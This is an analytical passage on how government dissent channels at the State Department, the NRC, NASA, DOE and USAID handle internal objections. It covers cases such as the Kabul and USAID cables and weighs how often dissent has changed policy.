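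It is hard to see whom the disguise protected, since the committee had asked for the memorandum by its author's name and Boyatt had already testified. In a statement published as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *On Dissent in Foreign Policy* (2023), he dismissed the idea that Kissinger was shielding him from retribution, since any retribution would come from the State Department. He thought Kissinger had fought to suppress the memorandum because it was right and Kissinger was wrong. Kissinger's concern for other junior officers may still have been sincere, but the secrecy also spared him embarrassment. Boyatt (2011) reports that almost thirty years after the crisis, Kissinger told retired diplomats at a lunch that the memorandum had been "prescient" and had not received the attention it deserved.

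Boyatt came to doubt his choice not to go outside the department, writing in The Foreign Service Journal's *In Defense of Dissent* (2016) that it had "haunted" him ever since. He thought that going public might have forced a change of policy, prevented the coup and saved the life of his friend Roger Davies, the American ambassador in Cyprus, whom a gunman killed in August 1974. He also complained that taking views to the press is called "leaking" when career diplomats do it and "strategic communications" when an administration does.

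The formal dissent could not have prevented the coup, because Boyatt wrote it more than three weeks afterward. To stop the coup, he would have had to publicize the warnings he was sending through ordinary channels that spring. Publicity might have made Ioannidis hesitate, but it might also have ended Boyatt's influence on the government's response. In the talk to younger diplomats, Boyatt listed keeping the fight inside the building among the reasons his career survived. He told POGO that he stood by his decision because going outside would have turned management against later dissenters.

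### Waiting twenty-five years

For decades, historians could not check the department's work, even after the issues had cooled. In 1997 the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, requested every dissent message and reply under the Freedom of Information Act. The department took about six years to refuse. On appeal in 2005, it released 67 documents in whole or in part and withheld about 530, saying they were part of the government's internal deliberations. These numbers come from the Archive's *Complaint* (2017), which opened a later lawsuit.

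Under a law that President Obama signed on June 30, 2016, an agency can no longer use the exemption for deliberations to withhold records that were at least 25 years old when someone requested them. The Archive filed a new request the same day for dissents up to July 4, 1991, and sued in April 2017 after receiving no records. The first batch came out in 2018. POGO credits the lawsuit with the release of Boyatt's memorandum and puts the wait at over 30 years, though the date of the lawsuit would make it more than 42.

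Under the 25-year limit, the department can keep using this exemption against requests for the July 2021 Kabul cable until July 2046, and for the March 2025 cable on USAID until March 2050. By then most of the officials responsible will have retired, so the limit helps historians far more than anyone trying to correct a policy. Even after 25 years, the department may withhold parts of a message for other reasons, such as classification.

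The department has used the argument about candor even to withhold a dissent from the person who wrote it. In March 1994 Wayne Merry, the chief analyst of Russian politics at the embassy in Moscow, wrote a 70-paragraph cable arguing that the American push for radical economic reform would fail and turn Russians against the United States. Some years after he retired in 1998 he asked for a copy. The department refused, and refused again on appeal. According to Merry's *1994 Moscow Embassy Dissent Channel Message*, the department said that giving a dissent to its writer might discourage others from using the channel. That seems unlikely, and the department may have worried more that Merry would publish the copy. The National Security Archive's *The Long Telegram of the 1990s* (2024) announced the cable's release, thirty years after he wrote it and after another lawsuit.

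Merry also came to regret using the channel. When some of his colleagues at the embassy would not clear the cable, Ambassador Thomas Pickering offered to send it with normal distribution across the government, labeled as Merry's personal view. The embassy's Treasury representative objected even to that, saying it would give Larry Summers, then a senior Treasury official, "a heart attack". Merry was tired of arguing and chose the Dissent Channel instead. A few senior officials saw the cable, and the Deputy Secretary sent the embassy a thoughtful response, but Merry believes the cable played no real part in the debate in Washington.

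Secrecy deprives a dissenter of potential allies. An openly circulated cable can persuade a colleague at the Treasury or give an analyst elsewhere a point missing from their own argument, but a Dissent Channel message has to persuade one of its few readers. The channel also suited Merry's opponents, because it kept his argument from the people they did not want to read it.

One remedy is to let authors decide whether to publish their dissents. According to POGO, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants, lets dissenters ask for publication with or without their names, and managers then remove sensitive material. This would have suited Merry. But a Secretary who knows an author can publish may wonder whether the message is really advice. A delay of a few years would reduce that suspicion and still be much shorter than 25 years.

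### The Kabul cable in Congress

The 1975 dispute returned in 2023, when Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, subpoenaed the Kabul cable and the department's reply. The department sent summaries instead, about one page for a four-page cable. It argued that sharing dissents outside the department would have a "profound chilling effect" on future authors, and cited its refusal in the Boyatt case as a precedent. Pike's committee had tried to prevent this by stating, in its resolution accepting the amalgamation, that the compromise was not a precedent affecting its own right to documents.

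Holly Holzer, who later wrote with Sara Berndt about the channel's history, was the official who led the briefing on the summaries. According to McCaul's letter of complaint, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, she could not explain how names and identifying details could account for nearly three missing pages. The briefers also said that the rules strictly forbid sharing dissents outside the department. McCaul pointed out that if a dissent's author works at another agency, the rules require a copy to go to the head of that agency.

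McCaul offered to accept the cable without names or to read it in a closed room. On May 23 he and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, read it at the State Department. McCaul (2023) then wrote to Blinken that the summary had not conveyed the urgency of the original, and asked for access for all 51 members of the committee. Other members read the cable later that year. McCaul was a political opponent with an interest in finding the summary inadequate, but one would also expect a summary to be inadequate when an agency under investigation shortens the evidence by three-quarters.

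McCaul called the access "unprecedented" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Reads Afghanistan Dissent Channel Cable and State Response*. That may be an exaggeration, because according to POGO, the department had reportedly given Congress the text of the 2016 Syria cable with the 51 names removed.

In the same statement, McCaul cited three retired ambassadors, Boyatt, Ryan Crocker and James Jeffrey, as affirming that access for Congress would not have a chilling effect. Crocker said that Congress had an obligation to seek such reports and the executive an obligation to provide them, but he wanted the names redacted. Boyatt said that disclosure forces the bureaucracy to confront its mistakes. Jeffrey's quoted words support McCaul's claim most directly. He found it very hard to understand why the authors would see access as a deterrent, and thought the prospect of later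 review would encourage the department to take dissent seriously.

Jeffrey's argument has some merit, because outside review could raise an author's chance of being heeded. But retired ambassadors no longer face promotion boards, and a junior officer may see the risk differently. The historical evidence is thin. The channel's record year, 1977, came only two years after the fight over Boyatt's memorandum, so that fight did not visibly deter dissent, though the change of administration could have hidden a smaller chilling effect.

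A few members of Congress could read a dissent, with the names removed, after the decision has been carried out. This seems a reasonable compromise because it keeps most of the benefit of secrecy and lets someone outside the department compare the warning with the response. It does not protect an author whose knowledge or writing style identifies them, and the members may leak what they read.

### A thousand signatures

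The department's briefers told McCaul's staff that most dissent cables have only one or two signers. Within a few days in early 2017, more than 1,000 employees signed one opposing President Trump's first ban on travel from several Muslim-majority countries. The cable leaked, and White House press secretary Sean Spicer said the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". Several senators wrote to Secretary of State Rex Tillerson that Spicer's remark seemed intended as "a veiled threat".

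Spicer left out the option the Dissent Channel exists to provide, which is to object to a policy and still carry it out. The rules forbid pressuring employees not to use the channel, and an employee could easily take his remark as pressure. But he was responding to what had become a public protest by government staff against a presidential order only three days old. The Nation described a growing trend of dissenters leaking their memos, which it traced to Brady Kiesling, a diplomat who resigned over the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

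A cable with a thousand signers is very hard to keep secret, so anyone who collects that many signatures has in effect chosen a petition, even if it is labeled a dissent cable. Suppose each person who sees the draft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it to a reporter, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is about 1% with ten signers, 5% with 51, and 63% with 1,000.

How much does a leader learn from the extra signatures? If the signers reached their views independently, a great deal. But colleagues read the same reports and talk to each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula for averaging opinions treats n people whose errors have a correlation of ρ as equivalent to

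n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a modest correlation of 0.1, 51 signers are worth about 8.5 independent judgments and 1,000 signers are worth about 9.9. However many people sign, the total never reaches 10. The formula also assumes that all the signers know equally much, whereas a long list usually includes many people who work on something else.

The thousand signers were about 4% of the department's Foreign Service and civil service employees, so their number does not show what most employees thought. Some of the rest supported the ban, while others may have been afraid to sign or may never have seen the draft.

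If many of the officials who must carry out a policy sign a cable against it, the leader can expect resignations and perhaps grudging work, which is worth knowing even if the officials are mistaken. Signing in a group is also safer than signing alone, so a mass cable may bring out views that officials would otherwise withhold for fear of reprisal. But a leader judging whether a policy will work would usually learn more from ten signers with direct knowledge, and a paragraph on how each of them knows, than from a thousand names.

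### The cable on USAID

In March 2025 more than 700 people signed a cable to Secretary of State Marco Rubio protesting the dismantling of USAID. They asked him to stop the layoffs, restore foreign aid and resume vital programs. The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable* reported that some signed anonymously and that organizers were still collecting signatures at publication. *Hundreds of US diplomats join letter to Rubio* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Arab News, described the cable as "expected to be filed" in the Dissent Channel, so the public could read about it before it reached its official recipient.

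According to *2025 AFSA Award Winners* (Parkhomenko, 2026), the ten officers who later won AFSA's award for the cable did submit it that month. One of them, Andrea Capellán, told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that "the cable's existence was publicly denied by the Secretary of State". She did not say when or in what words, and no record of Rubio denying it has come to light, so the denial remains her claim. If he did deny it in the first days of March, he may have been literally correct, because the organizers had a draft and a list of names but had not yet filed the cable.

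The department could easily settle whether it received the cable by confirming the date of receipt. This would reveal no names or secrets, and much of the text is already public. The current rules do not require the department to confirm anything to outsiders, so a Secretary could deny receiving a dissent, and the dissenters would have trouble proving otherwise without breaking confidentiality.

The Journal credits the cable with prompting congressional inquiries. If so, it worked as a petition, since Congress does not receive dissent messages and presumably learned of this one from the press. The cable did not save the agency, but another author, Eric Burkett, was proud of having taken a stand "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been".

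### Leaks and trust

Some people conclude from the leaks that leaders should rely on fewer career officials. Phillip Linderman, chairman of the Ben Franklin Fellowship, argues in The American Spectator's *State Department Leakers Undermine Diplomacy* that leaks give Rubio "full license" to vet senior career diplomats closely. Diplomats' representatives say that an officer who loses an argument will carry out the policy or resign. Linderman replies that some instead leak to sabotage policies that millions of Americans voted for.

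His examples are mostly ordinary cables and negotiating papers, but the argument also applies to dissents. A Secretary who expects frank conversations to leak to the press will have fewer of them. Career officials who want a leader's trust have good reason to condemn leaks, and Linderman says most of them do.

A leader who acts on this advice loses the counsel of everyone excluded, including the many who never leaked anything. After the Dhaka telegram, which Rogers and Kissinger expected to leak, Nixon and Kissinger cut themselves off from the department's South Asia experts, according to Gurman, and ignored them when the crisis became a war. Excluded officials then have less hope of being heard inside, which makes going to a reporter more tempting. Investigating particular leaks does less of this damage than vetting diplomats for loyalty, which may also miss the leakers because they have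 every reason to appear loyal.

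## Who must answer a dissent: reporting and resolution compared

The fifth condition of a working bypass is that the reader weighs the message on its merits. Outsiders can rarely observe this, because a Secretary who rejects a dissent after careful thought behaves much like one who never considers it. The written reply is usually the best evidence. If it addresses the dissenter's facts and explains why the policy should stand anyway, somebody has probably weighed the argument, whereas an official could restate the policy without reading the dissent.

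POGO distinguishes reporting mechanisms, which make an agency's leaders aware of a disagreement and require little else of them, from resolution mechanisms, which require the agency to investigate the disagreement and reach a finding. The State Department's Dissent Channel is a reporting mechanism, so it meets its own standard whenever senior officials learn of a view they would otherwise have missed, even if nobody works out who was right.

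### The State Department's replies

The department keeps most of its replies secret, so the evidence about their quality is a few anecdotes, mostly unflattering. In 1975 one dissenter called the reply to his cable "mealy-mouthed". Several former employees told POGO that more recent replies may simply repeat the administration's position. Elzar Camper, a security specialist who argued in 2017 that his bureau should have more power to vet visa applicants, later wrote that the department's leaders expressed some appreciation but did not engage with his main concerns. John Kerry's meeting with signers of the Syria cable seems to have been an exception.

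These judgments come from people who lost the argument, and such people are rarely satisfied with the reasons they receive. A reply can also be evasive because its author does not know the real reason for a policy or cannot reveal it, as with the reply to Dhaka in 1971.

Joseph Cassidy, who advised a colleague to save the channel for the issue of her career, had used it himself about five years after the 2003 invasion of Iraq to challenge the American embassy's political strategy there. He remembers hearing that his message came up at a meeting of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign policy. The policy did not change, and he does not recall a formal reply. Much later, he heard informally from the Policy Planning Staff that his memo had merit, but "not enough to stop 'the train moving down the tracks.'"

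Cassidy's message went further than the rules require, but he never got an explanation. The remark about the train might mean that officials thought his strategy was better but that changing course mid-war would do more harm than good, which would be a judgment on the merits. It might also mean that nobody wanted to reopen a settled question. With a proper written reply, Cassidy would have known which reason applied and could have responded to it.

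### How the nuclear regulator settles a disagreement

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant. An employee or contractor can use it to challenge an established agency position on a technical, legal or policy question. In a directive, the NRC (2023) set out five steps, with time goals that add up to 135 business days:

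1. Screening (10 days). The author explains what the agency's position is, why it is wrong, what could happen if it stays the same, and what the alternatives are. A program manager accepts or rejects the submission and must give the author reasons for a rejection.
2. Informal settlement (10 days). The manager may bring the author and the decision-maker together. If they agree on a solution, the author can withdraw the case.
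3. Choosing a panel (10 days). The panel normally has three members, including one from a list that the author may supply. As far as possible, nobody who helped form the disputed position should serve.
4. Review and report (75 days). The panel writes a summary of the issues and asks the author to agree to it. It then reads records, interviews people and reports its conclusions.
5. Decision (30 days). A senior manager, normally the head of the office that issued the disputed document, decides the case and explains the decision in writing.

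Employees, but not contractors, can then appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, the agency's top career official. An author who wants to stay anonymous can ask a manager to act as a surrogate, submitting the opinion and relaying messages. Authors can also ask the agency to publish the case.

The agreed summary makes it harder for the panel to substitute an easier question for the one the author asked. The directive also instructs panels to disregard the author's qualifications and possible motives. That rule might have helped someone like Arthur Purcell, whose superiors in Australia found him stubborn and self-righteous.

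Panels can criticize the agency bluntly. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) reviews the agency's handling of an illegal waste shipment from a nuclear plant in Washington State and answers the dissenter's objections point by point. On one point, the panel interviewed the leader of the inspection team, who said other deficiencies had contributed to the shipment. The panel found several of them in the agency's inspection report, including inaccurate surveys of the waste. It wrote that it "could not understand the rationale" for accepting the plant operator's review of how far the problem extended, and ruled that the objection was substantiated.

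The NRC process is weakest at the decision, because the panel's conclusions do not bind the decision-maker, who normally runs the office whose position is in dispute. The State Department has a similar problem, because officials may help to answer criticism of their own policy. But an NRC manager who rejects a dissent must give reasons that an independent reader can follow, and knows that the dissenter has the panel's report and may appeal.

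Appeals sometimes work. In 2019 an NRC employee who had objected to the agency's position on a type of reactor fuel appealed after losing the first decision. The executive director thanked him and promised "several important changes" to the agency's processes. POGO finds that such changes are not uncommon at the NRC and that resolution mechanisms are much more likely than reporting mechanisms to produce identifiable changes. Some of that difference may be due to subject matter, since an inspection procedure is easier to amend than a war strategy.

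### Slow reviews and frightened employees

Few NRC employees file differing professional opinions. Between 2010 and 2018 the agency received a little over three a year, compared with almost fifteen objections a year through the Non-Concurrence Process, which it set up in 2006 for employees who object to a document still in draft. That process is simpler, and an office probably finds it easier to change a draft than to admit that a published position is wrong.

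Reviews were also slow. Most differing opinions between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a goal of 120. Dissenters seem to have minded the delays less than managers did. In a 2013 survey, 89% of respondents thought the panel's review was timely, and in 2018 most dissenters cared more about whether the processes were effective than whether they were efficient.

In a 2016 survey that may have had only one respondent, 100% said that filing a differing opinion had hurt them, for example through lost responsibilities or exclusion from meetings. Lochbaum (2018) raises the possibility of a single respondent in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, because the result for every question was either 100% or 0%. Dave Lochbaum, who then worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes the agency, had heard privately from more than one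 person who reported harm after filing. He also estimated that about nine people answered the 2013 survey, so the 89% who were happy with the timing were probably eight people. The agency blacked out the survey figures because it had asked so few people that readers might identify them, according to the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

If half of all authors suffered some harm, a survey with one respondent would show 100% harm half the time, and a survey with three would show it one time in eight. People with a grievance may also be more likely to reply. The 2016 result is therefore nearly worthless as an estimate of how common reprisal is.

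Much better evidence comes from a 2015 survey of the whole agency, in which Lochbaum reports that only 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. The NRC concluded in its own study that fear of reprisal may keep employees quiet, though the data did not conclusively show reprisal was pervasive. Troy Pruett, who oversaw reactor projects in one of the agency's four regions, complained in 2017 that senior executives had called differing opinions "nuclear bombs". A former diplomat similarly called State's Dissent Channel a "nuclear option".

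In the earlier rule, p is the chance that leaders heed a message and c is the expected harm to the dissenter's career. A resolution mechanism can raise p without lowering c. It may even raise c, because a written finding in the dissenter's favor embarrasses a particular office.

### The faster process of 2026

The NRC has since set out to make both of its processes much faster. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the agency to let differing opinions delay its work only in proportion to their importance for safety, and a later executive order demanded broader reform. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency announced in March that it would aim to resolve differing professional opinions in 11 to 21 business days instead of 135, and non-concurrences in 11 to 15 instead of 59. Employees now use the two processes a total of about ten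 times a year or less, down from about eighteen times a year between 2010 and 2018.

Some of the time savings should be harmless, because reviewers used to do this work on top of their normal jobs and will now do nothing else until they finish. If a panelist used to spend one day a week on a case, a 75-day review contained only 15 days of work. The agency will also check whether it has already dealt with the same issue. Two trial runs averaged 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences, which were already the quicker kind of case.

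It is unclear whether the three-member panel will remain. The 2023 directive gave authors up to 10 business days to respond to the summary of issues, almost half of the longest new target. An agency trying to meet the new targets may be tempted to drop the panel or to write the summary without waiting for the author.

A bigger worry is a new screening tool that ranks each dissent by its importance for safety. The agency spends more effort on those that rank higher. Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many of the disputes are "not all that safety significant". He may be right, and spending nine months on a trivial dispute would be wasteful. But a dissenter is often arguing that the agency has underestimated a danger. If the person applying the tool relies on the agency's existing view of that danger, the agency will spend the least effort on dissents about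 the dangers it most underestimates.

The faster process arrived while the NRC was rewriting much of its rulebook. In March 2026 the Commission approved changes to reactor inspections, including the criteria for deciding which findings count as more than minor (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). An NRC staff paper proposing the changes had disclosed that an employee filed a non-concurrence about those criteria, so the commissioners could learn of the dissent before they voted to approve the changes.

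In September two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and differing opinion about the wider overhaul, and for management's responses. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), gave the agency 15 days. If the NRC complies, Congress will be able to compare each objection with management's response. The State Department resisted allowing such a comparison in the dispute over the Kabul cable.

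### NASA, the Energy Department and USAID

NASA created its main dissent process after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. As POGO described it in 2020, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendations. A manager then decides. A dissenter who is unhappy with the decision can appeal as far as the head of NASA, which had happened at least twice by then. In an emergency, the two sides can argue their cases in person instead of in writing.

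NASA usually puts a decision on hold while someone is contesting it. A manager may go ahead anyway, but only by acknowledging the risk and accepting responsibility for it. This gives managers a personal reason to take the objection seriously, and it keeps minor complaints from stopping a whole program. The State Department has no similar rule, and copying NASA's would be difficult because delay is often a policy in itself. A hold on Obama's decision not to strike Syria would have changed nothing, but a hold on Biden's decision to leave Afghanistan would have kept American troops there.

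NASA also has an older, anonymous system for safety concerns. Employees and contractors mail their reports to an outside contractor, who removes identifying details before passing them on. Investigators may not try to find out who wrote them. People had used the system at least 808 times in 33 years, or almost 25 times a year. Anonymity may partly explain the heavier use, but reporting a hazard is also less confrontational than telling a manager that a decision is wrong.

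The Energy Department started its process in 2005 for technical concerns about the environment, safety and health. It covers the department's contractors, who employed over 95,000 people in 2020, compared with about 14,000 government employees. Contractors can appeal to headquarters, which they cannot do at the NRC. That appeal matters because the first decision-maker may be a senior manager at the dissenter's own company. The review panel can be a single person, but a decision-maker needs a senior department official's approval to depart from its recommendations, so the panel's view carries more weight than at the NRC.

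USAID's Direct Channel, which opened in 2011, was an email account run by the deputy administrator's office. Like State's channel, it was a reporting mechanism, but it also accepted messages from contractors and covered a wider range of subjects. Hardly anyone used it. Donald Steinberg, the deputy administrator who helped create it, could remember one message in his time, and Susan Reichle, a later senior official, recalled a handful a year. She thought employees could easily reach the agency's leaders in other ways. That does not explain why contractors, who had less access, made so little use of it. Many of them may never have heard of the channel.

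In 2013 José Garzón, a USAID officer, used the Direct Channel to complain about how few Hispanic people the agency employed. He later wrote that his dissent "bounced like a dead cat". Steinberg told POGO that the agency changed its hiring standards in response, after finding that screening out applicants without a master's degree had removed a disproportionate share of minority candidates. Both accounts could be true if nobody told Garzón what his message had achieved, since a poor reply can make a channel look useless to its users even when it works.

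Resolution mechanisms can also go largely unused. The Food and Drug Administration's center for evaluating drugs has a panel process, but in the nine years to 2020 its ombudsman received only two submissions and rejected both for not meeting the criteria, so no panel met.

### Could a panel judge foreign policy?

Panels work best when both sides accept the same standard. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case in which one of two emergency diesel generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant exploded during a test. The license let the reactor run for up to 10 days with one generator, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. The NRC agreed, and staff filed differing opinions. How much risk the public should bear is a question of values, but laws, regulations and the plant's license had already settled much of it, so the panel could concentrate on whether the longer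 period met the standard.

A panel could answer only some of the questions that foreign policy dissents raise. In 1971 a panel could have checked the Dhaka consulate's reports of killings against other sources, and compared Archer Blood's forecast of an independent Bangladesh with those of other experts. It could not have settled whether an opening to China was worth American silence about the killings, because that was a judgment about values.

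Unless the White House had told the panel about China, the panel would not have known that this was the question and would probably have sided with the dissenters. The White House could have told a few trusted people the secret, but people it chose might not have been independent.

The Kabul cable would have suited a panel better. A few people with access to the files could probably have established within days that the department had no plan for evacuating people from a city under Taliban control. But the panel would have needed a short deadline. Counting from July 13, 2021, the NRC's old goal of 135 business days would have ended in late January 2022. Its new target of 11 to 21 business days would have ended between July 28 and August 11, 4 to 18 days before Kabul fell on August 15.

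A panel could also have made things worse. Even a careful one might have trusted the more optimistic intelligence assessments and ruled against the signers, and Blinken could then have cited an official finding that the warning was mistaken. A panel on a question like this should estimate how likely the dissenters are to be right and how bad the consequences would be if they are, because even a 20% chance of losing Kabul in August would have justified extensive preparation.

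NASA's joint document may be easier for the State Department to adopt than the NRC's panel. The dissenter and the office responsible for the policy would together write down the facts they agree on and the forecasts and values they disagree about, and the Secretary would decide. Neither side could misstate the other's case, and a reply that merely restated the policy would be obviously inadequate. But if the policy had a secret purpose, the document would leave it out.

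Staff time is not a serious obstacle. Even full panels would need only about two and a half full-time employees, assuming nine dissents a year, three panelists each and 21 working days per case. A Secretary would have more reason to fear the resulting document, which would list everything the department had conceded to its critics. If the policy failed, a congressional committee would ask for the document.

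## How often dissent has changed policy

Most dissenters write to change policy, though they also value a thoughtful reply. No Dissent Channel message is publicly known to have permanently reversed a major decision. A few led to smaller changes, and the effects of several hundred others are unknown.

### Counting the messages

One often-repeated figure is 123 dissent messages from 1971 to 2011. Berndt and Holzer count 404 in the department's retired files and report an average of almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017. The dates attached to the smaller figure are almost certainly wrong. Bird gave the number 123 in November 1984, for the thirteen years since the channel began, and later writers seem to have mistakenly applied it to the period up to 2011. His count is more than nine a year, close to Berndt and Holzer's average.

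In the same 2011 issue of The Foreign Service Journal as Boyatt's article, Susan Maitra, an editor at the journal, reported 200 messages by 1991 and listed 106 more for 1994 to 2010. If the total had reached 404 by the end of 2017, the nine years her figures don't cover (1992, 1993 and 2011 to 2017) must account for the other 98, or about eleven a year. Of the years she listed, only 2010 had more than that. Either people used the channel more after 2010, or the retired files include messages that she missed.

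The record year, 1977, had 28 messages according to Bird, 30 according to Maitra and 33 according to Berndt and Holzer. The last figure is probably the best sourced, since Berndt and Holzer knew the department's own files. Bird relied on interviews because the cables were classified, and he missed some. He thought the first was Jack Perry's protest against the bombing of North Vietnam at Christmas 1972, but the National Security Archive has published one from July 1972. They may also have counted differently, and grouping a few of Arthur Purcell's many cables from Melbourne could explain the whole gap.

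About 50 of the first 200 messages were on general topics such as housing allowances, so a success rate for foreign policy dissents should exclude them.

### Why use fell under Reagan

Maitra counts 75 messages in President Carter's four years, or almost 19 a year, and 84 in the next twelve years under Reagan and the first President Bush, or 7 a year. The drop came quickly. Bird (1984) reported in *Ronald Reagan's Foreign Service* that there were 15 messages in 1981 and five in 1983.

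Officers had specific reasons to be afraid. Reagan's transition team told William Bowdler, the career officer in charge of Latin America, to clear his desk by inauguration day, and the administration removed other officials who had worked on Central America. Conservative magazines had printed lists of diplomats they wanted removed. The Foreign Service Journal (1985) reported that officers also doubted the channel was useful. A reform group in the Open Forum, known as the Sages, charged that neither the Secretary nor the Under Secretary ever saw the messages.

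But the Carter years may be the unusual ones. Maitra's figures for 1994 to 2010 average about six a year under presidents of both parties, so the Reagan years look fairly normal. Carter's administration had a reputation for welcoming dissent, and its emphasis on human rights may have given officers new grounds for challenging American support for dictators.

### Reversals, adjustments and later thinking

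A dissent can influence policy to different degrees:

- **Decision reversed:** leaders undo or abandon the decision the dissenter objected to, at least partly because of the dissent.
- **Policy adjusted:** leaders keep the policy but change part of it, or its timing.
- **Later thinking affected:** nothing changes at the time, but the argument influences how officials handle a later question.

The last of these is the easiest to claim and the hardest to disprove. Kissinger eventually praised Thomas Boyatt's Cyprus memorandum, but it may never have changed any of his decisions.

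Dissent came closest to reversing a policy under Carter, when junior officers at the American mission to the United Nations objected to a decision to vote for seating the Khmer Rouge as Cambodia's delegation. Don McHenry, a senior diplomat at the mission, disagreed with them but thought their argument deserved a serious debate, so he helped redraft their message. According to Bird, the message changed Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's mind. The department's East Asia bureau then persuaded him to support the vote again. One officer who agreed with the bureau told Bird that unseating the Khmer Rouge would have alienated friendly governments in Southeast Asia and rewarded Vietnam's aggression. The dissenters lost, but the channel served its purpose because the Secretary seriously considered both arguments.

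Bird also describes two adjustments. An officer in Panama warned that the Pan American Highway was dangerous for American travelers, and warning signs went up. In 1984 an officer in Geneva challenged a rule that American delegations must oppose all new UN spending. The officer pointed out that the rule would make them vote against a study of human rights in Soviet-occupied Afghanistan. An assistant secretary backed the officer, and the dispute went up twice to the department's top officials, who kept the rule but let the ambassador to the UN make exceptions. The Reagan administration would probably have welcomed the study, which likely helped the officer's case.

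The recent dissent most likely to have led to an adjustment is David Holmes's, from early 2013. He argued that the department's confusing division of responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan had "hindered our diplomatic effectiveness". According to POGO, AFSA gave him an award and credited him with prompting the department's leaders to reassess their approach. The Obama administration reportedly planned to close the special representative's office that Holmes had criticized, and the Trump administration did close it. But the closure came about four years after his dissent, and the office, which was created for the war, probably became easier to close as the war wound down.

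AFSA's president, Eric Rubin, said Holmes's message was so influential "that it went all the way to the secretary of state". The rules already require the Policy Planning Staff to send every dissent to the Secretary, so his remark suggests that people who know the channel well don't expect the Secretary to read these messages.

Elzar Camper's 2017 dissent on visa vetting had a more modest effect. His bureau used some of his recommendations as talking points in meetings with White House staff. That may have influenced later thinking, though no policy change is publicly linked to the dissent.

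In 1997 the State Department told its ambassadors to press other governments to weaken a proposed ban on antipersonnel landmines. Donald Steinberg, the ambassador to Angola, had seen what mines did to civilians there, and in a dissent cable he called the American position "indefensible". The United States has never joined the treaty. President Obama restricted American use of these mines outside Korea in 2014, but he might have done so without the cable, because many other people had campaigned against the mines for seventeen years.

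The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the dissents of four diplomats over Iraq shifted the administration's policy. Ann Wright, John Brady Kiesling and John Brown objected to the war in 2003 and resigned. In 2004 Keith Mines argued from Budapest that the UN should take charge of Iraq's political transition. They were opposing a decision by the President, as the signers of the Syria cable would be in 2016, and they had few allies. Kopp contrasts the three resignations over Iraq with 1968, when 266 Foreign Service officers resigned. *The Duty of Diplomatic Dissent*, an article written after the invasion, called the policy impact of dissent "unimpressive" and argued that dissenters need pressure from domestic politics to succeed.

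The public record cannot show whether the Gaza dissents of 2023 and 2024 made any difference, because members of Congress, allied governments and many voters were also pressing President Biden to change course. About 100 State and USAID employees signed a dissent in the autumn of 2023 that urged a cease-fire, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken told staff that November that their views were informing policy. The following March, the United States let the UN Security Council pass a resolution demanding a cease-fire, and in May Biden held back a shipment of large bombs. Most other arms deliveries continued.

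### Bosnia and the Dayton Accords

There is only weak evidence that the channel helped end the war in Bosnia, its most impressive claimed success. The Congressional Research Service wrote that a leaked Dissent Channel message from 1992 "has been credited as an impetus to the Dayton Accords", the 1995 agreement that ended the war.

The best-documented dissent on Bosnia dates from April 1993 and did not go through the channel. Twelve officials wrote to Secretary of State Warren Christopher, urging military action against the Serb forces besieging Sarajevo and other cities. Their lead speaker, the Yugoslavia desk officer, describes the episode in an oral history interview, *Janet Bogue* (Bogue, 2025). She recalls that people between her office and the Secretary's were rewriting memos to play down the atrocities, so the group looked for a way around them. A friend on Christopher's staff handed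 him the letter through his car window in the garage. He met all twelve the following Monday, listened courteously and asked how the United States would get out once it was in. Afterward they agreed "that nothing was going to change".

The letter leaked that week. The Los Angeles Times' *State Dept. Aides Urge Use of Military Force in Bosnia* reported that a top-level review of Bosnia policy had already begun. Madeleine Albright, the ambassador to the UN, had reportedly sent President Clinton her own memo urging air strikes. If Clinton had changed course that spring, the change could not have been credited to the twelve alone. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) reports that three officers resigned in August. One was Marshall Harris, who had started the letter, so he evidently did not think it had worked.

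Bogue says most of the letter's proposals had become policy a year later, but that a lot had happened in Bosnia by then. She is "reluctant to claim that the dissent changed policy". The war continued until late 1995. The National Security Archive describes almost three years of American drift before Dayton, and says the shock of the Srebrenica massacre in July 1995 forced the United States and its allies to form a coherent strategy.

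Mid-level officials may also have sent a separate message in 1992, since the Los Angeles Times called the 1993 letter "only the latest complaint" from them, but that message would have come even longer before Dayton. The 1993 letter may have affected later thinking in one small way. Christopher soon hired Bogue, one of his critics, as a speechwriter, partly because he needed someone who knew Bosnia, and Bogue helped write what Christopher said about the war.

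### Rival verdicts

Berndt and Holzer say that dissent messages do have an impact. They say that leaders often work the arguments into discussions already under way, and that some messages have led to a policy review or a change of timetable. They also say that strong dissents that failed at the time have influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. But they don't name a policy that changed, and they say recent messages are still classified.

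Elizabeth Shackelford, a former diplomat, writes in her book about the channel that calling it a suggestion box would be generous and that it is "more accurate to picture it as a shredder". POGO, which quotes her, found "few public success stories" at any of the six agencies it studied, though it accepts that dissent occasionally helps an agency reassess a policy.

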